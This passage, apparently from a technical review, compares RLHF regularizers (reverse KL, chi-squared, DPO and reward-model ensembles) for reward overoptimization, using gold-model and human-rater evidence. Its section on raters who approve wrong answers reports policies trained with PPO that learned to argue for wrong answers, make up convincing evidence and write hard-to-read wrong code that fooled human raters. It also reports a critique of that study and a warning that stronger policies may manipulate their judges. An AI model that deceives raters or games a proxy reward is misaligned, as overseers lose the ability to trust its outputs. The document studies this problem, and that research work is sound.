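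The table adds a reverse KL policy that has moved exactly as far, in nats, as the best chi-squared policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy | Gold if C is −5 | Gold if C is +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| Reverse KL, $\beta = 16$ | 0.893 | 0.105 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| Reverse KL, $\beta = 1.47$ | 0.453 | 0.098 | 0.449 | 2.43 | 4.59 | −2.15 | 2.34 |
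| Chi-squared, $\beta = 0.109$ | 0 | 0.908 | 0.092 | 2.43 | 1.83 | 0.450 | 1.37 |

At 2.43 nats, the reverse KL policy has by far the higher proxy score. This is guaranteed because the exponential solution has the highest proxy score any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, they also saw a higher proxy score at the same divergence, but the gold score was no higher.

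If the judge scores C at +5 instead of −5, the proxy's preference for C is correct. With a weak enough penalty, both policies always answer C and score 5, so their peak scores tie. At a matched 2.43 nats, the order reverses and reverse KL leads by 2.34 to 1.37.

With both penalties tuned, chi-squared performs better when the judge's score for C is between about −8.9 and 1 (B's score). Above 1, both policies do best by always answering C. Below −8.9, any optimization against this proxy lowers the gold score, so both do best by staying at the reference policy.

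The ranking thus depends on how the judge scores a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries. We have little reason to expect a gold reward model to score such responses reliably if it was trained only on ordinary ones. Human raters might rate C lower than the gold model does or might not mind it, and either could change the ranking.

### The theoretical case for chi-squared

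The argument that Huang and colleagues make starts from the proxy's error. Let $\Delta$ be the proxy score minus the gold score for each response, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square size of $\Delta$ on the reference policy's own responses. Training on comparisons keeps $\varepsilon$ small, but the policy's average error is $\sum p\,w\,\Delta$, which puts more weight on the responses it has made more likely. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it:

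$$\left|\sum p\,w\,\Delta\right| \le \sqrt{\sum p\,w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum p\,\Delta^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

where $\chi^2 = \sum p(w-1)^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for the gaps between pairs of responses, which are all that comparisons reveal. It means that the chi-squared divergence limits how far the proxy can overstate a policy's quality.

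In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.47. For the reverse KL policy at 2.43 nats, the bound is 6.7, and the proxy overstates the gold score by 6.7. For the chi-squared policy at the same divergence, the bound is 1.9, and the proxy overstates the gold score by 1.4.

KL divergence gives no comparable limit when errors on rare responses can be very large. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 1,000 on a one-in-a-million response and right about everything else. Then $\varepsilon$ is only 1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but the proxy overstates the policy's quality by 10.

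Huang and colleagues use the bound to prove that, with the right $\beta$, their policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount that shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$. Here $n$ is the number of preference comparisons, and $C = 1 + \chi^2$ measures how far the comparison policy lies from the reference policy. With enough data, their policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can grow with how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

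They illustrate the failure with a four-response example. When the example's size parameter is ten, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. The first response is worth 0.5 and the last is worth 0. One of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which.

With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The comparisons then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The exponential policy with $\beta = 0.217$ gives its favored response 48% of the time. Its average gold score is 0.24, lower than both the reference policy's 0.30 and the 0.50 from always choosing the first response. The chi-squared policy with the same $\beta$ scores 0.40.

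If the learner happens to pick the right response, the exponential policy scores 0.72 and the chi-squared policy 0.60. The data are identical in the two cases, so they can't determine which regularizer is better. The chi-squared penalty reduces the loss when the proxy is wrong about responses that nobody rated, but it also reduces the gain when the proxy is right.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that real training may not meet:

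- The model must be able to represent the optimal policy exactly, which in this setting amounts to a reward model that can represent the true preferences. The argument that Ackermann and colleagues made about distribution shift starts from the opposite assumption.
- Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption no method that learns from a fixed dataset can have a guarantee of this kind, so the case for chi-squared is weaker if human raters don't fit the formula.
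- The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, so it is far too loose to predict win rates. A developer can use it to tell which method is safer in the worst case, but still needs an experiment to find out which gives better responses.

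The same paper considers a simpler fix for DPO, adding a term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely. Earlier guarantees for this fix assume that the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning that any average of two models in the set is also in the set. The set of neural networks of a fixed size is not convex. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the fix does no better than plain DPO.

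### The chi-squared penalty against DPO

A pure chi-squared penalty can't be used directly in DPO, because it can set a response's probability to zero, where DPO's derivation fails. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to it, giving $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2 + w\log w$. The derivative is $w + \log w$, so their loss is DPO's loss with $\log w$ replaced by $w + \log w$, plus a limit on extreme values.

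They compared this method with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4o as a simulated annotator. Both methods used the same learning rate, other shared settings, two values of $\beta$ and three training lengths. The table gives the final policy's win rate against a fixed baseline, with the standard error over three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Mixed chi-squared (%) | DPO (%) |
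|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The mixed penalty has the higher average in every row. The difference is only 0.7 points in the first row, where both methods do best, which is far smaller than the standard error of either figure. It is 51 points in the last row. The mixed penalty is clearly better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, but the two methods are tied in the setting a developer would choose.

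The same $\beta$ regularizes the two methods by different amounts. The mixed penalty includes both divergences, so for small changes it is twice as strong as DPO's, and the policies trained with it did stay much closer to the reference policy. DPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.1 to match the mixed penalty at 0.05, but Huang and colleagues tried nothing above 0.05 for either method. They chose 0.05 as a standard setting for DPO, so DPO might have improved with more regularization.

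In the three-response example, comparing the penalties at equal $\beta$ greatly exaggerates the difference between them. At $\beta = 1$, the reverse KL policy has a gold score of −4.7 and the chi-squared policy has 0.13. When $\beta$ is tuned separately for each penalty, the scores rise to 0.095 and 0.45. Chi-squared still scores higher, but most of the gap at $\beta = 1$ comes from a poor setting for reverse KL.

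The comparison also depends on when in training it is made. In runs of two passes through the data, DPO's win rate peaked at about half a pass and then declined, while the mixed penalty's kept improving before leveling off. The table's figures come from the end of each run, so they leave out DPO's early peak. Huang and colleagues say that their method is robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the table's $\beta$ values differ by only a factor of ten.

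They also analyze a version that trains a policy against a separate reward model, as PPO does, but their experiments cover only the DPO version. The evidence for the chi-squared penalty in this comparison therefore comes from one task, one small policy and one simulated annotator.

### Reward model ensembles

Another way to restrain the policy is to make the proxy itself more cautious. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons, with different random starting values for the layer that outputs the score and a different order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

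- **Mean optimization** uses the average score.
- **Worst-case optimization** uses the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted optimization** uses the average score minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

In the three-response example, suppose four of five proxies give C a score of 10 and the fifth gives it −2. The average is 7.6, so a policy trained on the average still drifts toward C. The two cautious rules give C −2 (the lowest score) and −3.9 (the average minus half the variance of 23). Under either rule, C now scores below A, and the policy can move almost entirely to B.

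The ensemble helps here only because one proxy disagrees. If all five give C a 10, all three rules return 10, and the ensemble is no better than a single proxy. Caution can also lower the gold score. If the judge's score for C is +5, the cautious ensembles reach a gold score of about 1, while a single proxy reaches 5.

In most experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, as Dubois and colleagues had done. With best-of-n, all three kinds of ensemble achieved a higher final gold score than a single 44-million-parameter proxy, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization within the range tested, but averaging did overoptimize when labels were noisy.

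The label noise helps make the contrast visible. Coste and colleagues mention that overoptimization was hard to observe with clean labels at the number of draws they could make. The ranking also held under other conditions, including 35% label noise.

Under PPO, the cautious ensembles still overoptimized somewhat without a KL penalty. A small penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped this with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

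For their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave each method the best final gold score. For the single proxy reward model, this was 0.01, which was too weak to prevent overoptimization but gave a higher final gold score than the stronger penalty that did prevent it. Selecting for no decline in gold score would therefore have favored the stronger penalty.

Even with the coefficient tuned this way, the ensembles outperformed the single proxies. The table gives the share of prompts on which each ensemble's final policy had a higher gold score than the single-proxy policies.

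| Combination rule | PPO, clean labels | PPO, 25% noise | Best-of-n, clean labels | Best-of-n, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.1% | 60.2% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Worst case | 59.4% | 62.2% | 57.1% | 58.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 60.2% | 63.0% | 57.2% | 58.2% |

The PPO figures have a standard deviation of about three points across the single proxies used for comparison, and the best-of-n figures about one point. All three kinds of ensemble beat a single proxy, but their order is much less certain, especially between the two cautious kinds.

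The ensembles' gain over single proxies also depended on how long the policy trained. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the policy moved more slowly, and Coste and colleagues doubled the usual 3,000 PPO steps. The gain was clearer in these longer runs. In a separate test with smaller proxies, the ensembles' performance remained stable when training was extended to 10,000 steps.

An experiment with only one proxy per method could also rank a regularizer too high or too low because of the random seed. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each of their five proxies separately, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

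Some of their sample responses contain factual errors that the gold model may miss. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle, which is about 14 miles south of downtown. The PPO policy trained on a single proxy named the right airport, put it 10 miles from the city center and repeated several times that it is a major hub. The policies trained on the two cautious ensembles named the same airport with less repetition, but one put it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. Coste and colleagues describe the cautious policies' responses as strong, but a human rater who checked the distances might disagree.

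Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share, and members that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels are likely to share some. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Where the rankings agree

Rafailov and colleagues tuned DPO, IPO and SLiC with equal effort, so no method had an advantage from tuning. At the largest policy size, IPO stood out because it declined little after its peak. This difference would matter more in a comparison at the end of training than in one at the peak.

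Ackermann and colleagues beat standard PPO with a method that changes both the proxy and the penalty, so their result doesn't show how much the new penalty contributed.

| Study | Methods compared | Policy size and judge | Tuning | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO with different reverse KL penalties | 1.2B; 6B gold model | several coefficients, mostly default PPO settings | matched KL | no measurable difference |
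| Coste and colleagues | single proxy and three kinds of ensemble, with reverse KL | 1.4B; 7B gold model | best KL coefficient for each method in the main PPO test | end of training | ensembles ahead of single proxy |
| Huang and colleagues | DPO and mixed chi-squared | 1B; GPT-4o | same two values of $\beta$ for both | end of training | tie at the best setting, chi-squared ahead elsewhere |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO and SLiC | 1B to 6.9B; GPT-4 | seven strengths for each method | win rate against KL | IPO declines least at the largest size |

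These studies agree that under heavy optimization with a weak reverse KL penalty, the gold score or win rate falls, and that more cautious methods lose less. They agree less on whether any method beats a well-tuned reverse KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gives no improvement over early stopping, and the chi-squared method matched DPO when each used its best setting. Only the ensembles kept a clear lead after researchers tuned the KL coefficient for every method.

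Even that lead would probably shrink if the methods were compared at their peak scores. A method that doesn't overoptimize scores best at or near the end of training, while a single proxy that overoptimizes scores best earlier. Comparing final scores therefore overstates the ensembles' advantage for a developer who can stop each run at the right time. Coste and colleagues report final scores for their main comparisons, so the size of the advantage at the peak is uncertain.

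To stop training at the peak, a developer has to judge many checkpoints, which costs much more with human raters than with a gold model. A regularizer that only prevents the decline has no advantage at the peak, but it could still help a developer who can't find the peak. Comparing regularizers at the end of training is closer to that developer's situation, provided that the testbed run is as long, relative to its peak, as the real run.

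None of these studies compares ensembles directly with a chi-squared penalty. Their results can't safely be combined into a single ranking, because the ensemble results come from PPO and best-of-n with a gold reward model, while the chi-squared results come from DPO with a simulated annotator. The differences between regularizers at their best settings are also small enough that the choice of judge could easily change the order.

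## Replacing the gold model with human raters

All the rankings of regularizers described so far came from model judges. To test whether people would rank the methods the same way, researchers have to train models with each method twice, once on model labels and once on human labels, and have people judge the models trained on human labels. AlpacaFarm did this, which makes it the most direct test of ranking transfer.

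### The same methods trained twice

Every method started from a LLaMA 7B model that Dubois and colleagues had fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses. This model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. In one pipeline, a pool of simulated annotators chose between the responses, with random flips added to their choices, and the same annotators without the flips judged the trained models. In the other pipeline, crowdworkers did both jobs. Each trained model's score is its win rate against Davinci003 on the 805 test instructions.

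On individual comparisons, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a further crowdworker did (66%). However, Dubois and colleagues kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworker applicants who agreed most with their own judgments on a 25-question test. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which is chance level.

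| Model | Simulated labels, simulated judge (%) | Human labels, human judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples (starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |

Expert iteration applies best-of-n to new instructions and fine-tunes the policy on the winning responses. Binary FeedME uses no proxy and fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response in each pair. The two supervised models were not trained on comparisons, so only their judges differ between the columns. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

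Across these six models, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. The better-known figure of 0.98 also includes four models that Dubois and colleagues did not train: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning. Even with a correlation this high, models with similar scores can swap places, and both reversals here are between such models.

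In simulation, the supervised model trained on more examples led by 2.5 points, but people preferred the one trained on fewer examples by 3.6 points. People also preferred PPO to ChatGPT, while the simulated judges ranked ChatGPT far ahead. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both people and simulated judges favor long answers. Under a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT without the limit won 89% of comparisons and PPO won 44%.

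The four methods that learned from comparisons ranked in the same order in both columns. This is good evidence that rankings transfer when methods work in quite different ways, but it doesn't test regularizers. Neighboring methods among these four were 4 to 8 points apart with human raters, whereas the mixed chi-squared penalty and DPO differed by 0.7 points at their best settings.

The human test also left out some methods. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation but has no human win rate. Dubois and colleagues also dropped Quark and binary reward conditioning because they did poorly in development. The experiment therefore can't show whether the simulator rejects methods that people would have liked.

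### A more consistent judge gave a worse ranking

Dubois and colleagues also tested how much the noise in their simulator mattered. They optimized progressively harder with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, using more PPO steps or more draws per prompt. They repeated this with feedback from crowdworkers, from the simulator's noisy pool of 13 annotators, and from a single GPT-4 prompt that always gives the same answer to the same question.

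With the GPT-4 judge, the decline in win rates disappeared and the ranking of methods changed. GPT-4 rated best-of-1024 well above PPO, but PPO had the higher win rate with human raters, 55.1% to 50.7%. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have chosen the wrong method and concluded that it was safe to optimize for much longer.

GPT-4 was not a poor judge of individual pairs. It agreed with the crowdworkers' majority about as often as another crowdworker did. The difference was in its consistency, which Dubois and colleagues measured by how often one annotation disagrees with the majority of three others:

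| Annotator | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single prompt | 0.10 |
| Simulated pool without flips | 0.26 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | 0.43 |

A proxy reward model can easily learn the preferences of a consistent judge, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. A judge that often agrees with people on single comparisons may therefore still rank training methods differently than people do.

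In a further test with best-of-n, Dubois and colleagues found that the random flips accounted for most of the overoptimization. Without flips, there was no decline even with the pool of 13 annotators. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. That choice partly explains why the simulated curve has the same shape as the human one. The match in ranking is stronger evidence, because they didn't choose the flip rate to produce it.

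Overoptimization can also occur without label noise. The gold score still fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, whose labels had no noise but whose proxies were often too small to copy the gold model well. Regularizers may help to different degrees with noisy labels and undersized proxies. For example, the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested had a much larger lead under best-of-n with noisy labels than with clean ones.

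Random flips are also a crude model of human error. They affect easy and hard comparisons equally often, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model people err mostly on close calls. People also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, which train the proxy to reward the wrong things rather than just weakening what it learns, as random errors do.

The noisy simulator that ranked methods well was a poor source of training data. When people judged the models, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, no better than the starting model's 44%. PPO trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. A simulator can therefore help a developer choose a method even if training on its labels doesn't improve the starting model.

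### Penalty strength has to be tuned again

The methods ranked in the same order with simulated and human labels, but the best hyperparameters differed. Dubois and colleagues tuned PPO's reverse KL coefficient separately in each pipeline and chose 0.002 for simulated labels and 0.02 for human labels. They attribute the difference to the scale of the proxy's scores and note that the right coefficient also depends on when training stops.

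Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scale of the proxy's scores changes with the judge. If raters prefer one response 70% of the time, the loss is smallest when the two scores differ by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If 25% of a perfectly consistent judge's labels are flipped, the better response wins 75% of the time and the best gap is $\log 3 = 1.10$. With no flips, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the scale depends on how long the proxy trains.

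Gao and colleagues had this problem with their noise-free labels and corrected for it afterward by rescaling the proxy scores. The rescaling made no difference to best-of-n and probably little to PPO without a penalty. With a penalty, the scale matters because the optimal policy depends on the proxy score divided by the penalty coefficient $\beta$. There is therefore no reason to expect a coefficient that works in their testbed to suit a proxy trained on human labels.

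However, noise alone probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. If every pair were equally hard, the crowdworkers' disagreement rate of 0.35 would mean that each picks the better response about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. The simulated training labels, at 0.43, would pick it about 65% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.64. The human scale would therefore be only about one and a half times as large. The rest of the difference may come from the stopping point or from chance in the tuning.

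Both coefficients are also very small. With a score gap of 1, the exact solution at $\beta = 0.02$ would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{50}$. PPO's performance peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, so early stopping was probably the main reason the policy stayed near the reference policy.

A developer who copies a coefficient from a testbed can thus be wrong by a factor of ten, and the effect of the error depends on the regularizer. Under the reverse KL penalty, if the right $\beta$ doubles one response's probability relative to another's, a $\beta$ ten times too small multiplies that relative probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Under the chi-squared penalty, the same error makes a response that should become twice as likely 11 times as likely, as long as no probability has reached zero.

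This gives the chi-squared penalty an advantage that doesn't appear when the methods are compared at their best settings. The advantage matters little to a developer who can afford to tune $\beta$ with human raters, but it may matter a lot to one who can't.

Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimization. Under stronger optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

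This is direct evidence that the rise and fall happens with human raters. The proxy can even become misleading, since under the strongest optimization raters judged higher-scoring summaries to be worse. But the experiment covers only one task and one regularizer at several strengths. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty and early stopping produce the same gold curve, but Stiennon and colleagues did not test whether this holds for human ratings.

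### Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy

Gao and colleagues consider the gap between the labels and what people want to be the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The resemblance between reward models also matters, because errors they share can make the gold score rise more than human-rated quality. Suppose a response's proxy score is the sum of three independent parts: human-rated quality, an error shared with the gold model, and an error unique to the proxy. The gold score is the sum of the first two. If all three parts are normally distributed with the same variance, selecting responses whose proxy score is 3 points above average raises each part by 1 point on average. The gold score therefore rises by 2 points, while human-rated quality rises by only 1.

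Two regularizers could both raise human-rated quality by 1 point but raise the gold score by different amounts. If the first stops the policy from exploiting the proxy's own errors but leaves the shared error at 1 point, its gold score rises by 2. If the second stops the policy from exploiting the shared error, its gold score rises by 1. Ensembles are particularly exposed to this problem because they can't correct errors that all their members share.

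Models from the same family are likely to share more errors than unrelated models. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for their policies, proxies and gold model. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators tended to prefer the first response shown and responses from the same model as the annotator. They randomized the response order and trained all methods on the same data, but warn that other biases may remain.

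Human raters don't expose a model's error when they share the bias behind it. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. They preferred responses containing lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average response length, from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the agreement between simulated and human rankings may therefore reflect a shared preference for longer responses, which may not match what users want.

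### Raters who approve wrong answers

Optimization can also make human judgment less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes every unit test (an average of 34 per problem).

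Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO and had people judge answers produced before and after training. For QuALITY, they used two proxy reward models, one trained on human judgments of arguments like those the policy wrote, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For APPS, the training signal was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. The QuALITY raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer. The APPS raters were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

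| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval (points) | Human error rate, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific proxy | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general proxy | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The raters spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, and slightly more on the programs.

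After training, the policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote, even though the policies had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

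The APPS result is a problem for treating human ratings as the final check on a testbed. The two-test signal agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), while the full set of tests agreed with them less well, at 0.49. By the usual standard, the two-test signal was a good proxy for human judgment, yet optimizing it produced programs that people wrongly approved. Human ratings would have kept rising while correctness barely improved.

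Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They examined the code and found that the QuALITY policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually lacked what it needed to answer correctly. The proxies could not reward it for being correct because they received only the question, the answers and the argument, and none of the story.

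When Chandna and colleagues first tried to reproduce the result, their trained policies answered almost every question with the same letter. The team then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the policy and the general proxy the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy score rose.

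Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people. For APPS, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that answers were limited to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. In a longer version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS effect.

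That version also includes a reply from the original team, who argue that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific proxy to mimic raters who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim but call the experiment a "model organism", a model built to show a failure so that researchers can study it.

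The raters' mistakes were real, so the experiment shows that people can approve more wrong answers after PPO. It is much less informative about how often this happens in well-designed training, at least for the reading task. The critics recovered accuracy by giving the policy and the proxy the information they needed, which suggests that a regularizer may not be the best remedy, though they did not test whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

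Neither the gold model experiments nor the human ones show what happens when a much more capable policy has learned to manipulate its judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws may break down once policies can manipulate the judge.

### Predicting the human curve from repeated ratings

The previous examples all needed people to judge the trained policies. Choi and colleagues tried to predict, before any training, how human ratings would change. Their method needs a set of responses, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings. It averages each response's ratings, which gives a better estimate of quality than a single rating would, and measures how that average varies with the proxy score.

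Let $z$ be the proxy score, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $h$ be the human score minus its average. The exact solution for the reverse KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{tz}$, where a larger $t$ means stronger optimization. For small $t$, this is about $1 + tz$. The average human score then rises by $t$ times the average of $hz$, written $E[hz]$, and the KL divergence is $K \approx t^2/2$. Substituting $t = \sqrt{2K}$ gives the leading term of the gain:

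$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,E[hz]$$

This is the formula introduced earlier, with $K$ in place of $d$. The average $E[hz]$ equals the correlation between proxy and human scores times the standard deviation of the human scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the leading term at 0.10 nats is 0.22 standard deviations. With perfect correlation, the leading term equals the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ that Aouad and colleagues derived.

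The second coefficient comes from carrying the expansion one step further:

$$B = E[hz^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,E[hz]\,E[z^3]$$

The first part is positive if responses with very high or very low proxy scores are better than average. The second part corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. A negative $B$ means the gain is already leveling off, but not that it will eventually fall.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula on existing ratings of summaries (SummEval), translations (WMT MQM) and stories (OpenMEVA). They used one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the human score. In a fourth test, they used GPT-4o's scores of the summaries as the proxy. They estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the responses and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating the split 50 times. The table gives the results at 0.10 nats, the largest divergence in their main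 checks. The units differ between rows.

| Data | Actual gain | Average error with $A$ only | Average error with $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| WMT MQM | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| OpenMEVA | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| SummEval with GPT-4o as proxy | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The predictions are accurate, and the second term improves them in every row, though hardly at all for the stories. A forecast based only on how consistent the human ratings were did much worse, with an error of 0.151 in the GPT-4o row. But the gains in these tests come from giving more weight to existing responses with high proxy scores, not from training a policy.

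In one further experiment, Choi and colleagues did train policies, applying DPO to a 3-billion-parameter model with 968 comparisons. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy and a different reward model in place of human raters. They reweighted 32 stored responses per prompt according to how much more likely DPO had made each one. At an average divergence of 0.04 nats, the score rose by 0.021, compared with 0.042 for the exact reverse KL solution on the same responses.

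The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain. Some of the divergence in real training thus comes from changes that don't improve the score, and the formula can't predict how much. No person rated the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formula predicts human ratings of a trained policy.

### When human scores favor one penalty over another

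The same expansion can be worked out for the chi-squared penalty, which Choi and colleagues did not consider. Its weights are exactly $1 + tz$ until a probability reaches zero. The coefficient $A$ is therefore the same as for reverse KL, and the second coefficient is $\tfrac{1}{3}E[hz]E[z^3]$. Subtracting it from the reverse KL coefficient gives

$$B_{\text{KL}} - B_{\chi^2} = E[hz^2] - E[hz]\,E[z^3]$$

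At the same small divergence, reverse KL does better than chi-squared if people like the responses with extreme proxy scores more than a linear fit of human ratings to proxy scores would predict, and worse if they like them less.

For example, suppose a quarter of the responses have a low proxy score ($z = -1.41$), half have a middle score (0), and a quarter have a high score (1.41). The table gives the exact gain in human score at 0.10 nats for three patterns of human taste, all with $A = 0.70$.

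| Human score of low, middle and high responses | Reverse KL gain | Chi-squared gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.70, 0, 0.70 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| −1.05, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.185 | 0.214 |
| −0.35, −0.35, 1.05 | 0.254 | 0.214 |

In the second row, the proxy can identify bad responses but can't tell good ones from average ones. Reverse KL does worse there because it concentrates more on the highest-scoring responses, which people like no better than the middle ones. In the third row, the responses the proxy scores highest are much better, and reverse KL does better. In the first row, the difference in $B$ is zero, and reverse KL's small lead comes from higher-order terms.

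Researchers could estimate this difference from repeated human ratings without training a policy, but the estimate would be noisy. Choi and colleagues found that the uncertainty interval for $B$ included zero in 25% to 53% of their splits. Adding a second expert rating per summary cut the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043. The median share of the forecast gain from $BK$ was only 1% to 13%, so the two penalties usually differ little in this range. The penalties differ greatly under strong optimization, where the formula no longer applies.

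### What is known about regularizers with human raters

None of these experiments had people compare policies trained on human labels with two different regularizers, each tuned to its best strength. Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of one penalty, and Dubois and colleagues compared training methods that differ in much more than their regularizers. So the rankings of chi-squared against reverse KL, and of ensembles against single proxies, are still extrapolated from model judges.

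There is some reason to expect the ensembles' lead to persist with human raters, because human labels are noisy and noise increased the lead in the testbed. But that noise was random, and the lead could shrink if most of the proxy's errors come from tastes that all the raters share.

Whether the chi-squared penalty beats reverse KL could depend on whose judgment is treated as gold. In the example with three responses, at matched KL divergence, reverse KL did better when the judge liked the rare response C, and chi-squared did better when the judge disliked it. If C is a persuasive wrong answer, a rater with three minutes might score it high, while an expert who checks it might score it low. Reverse KL would then come out ahead on the hurried rater's scores, and chi-squared on the expert's.

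## Larger policies and larger judges

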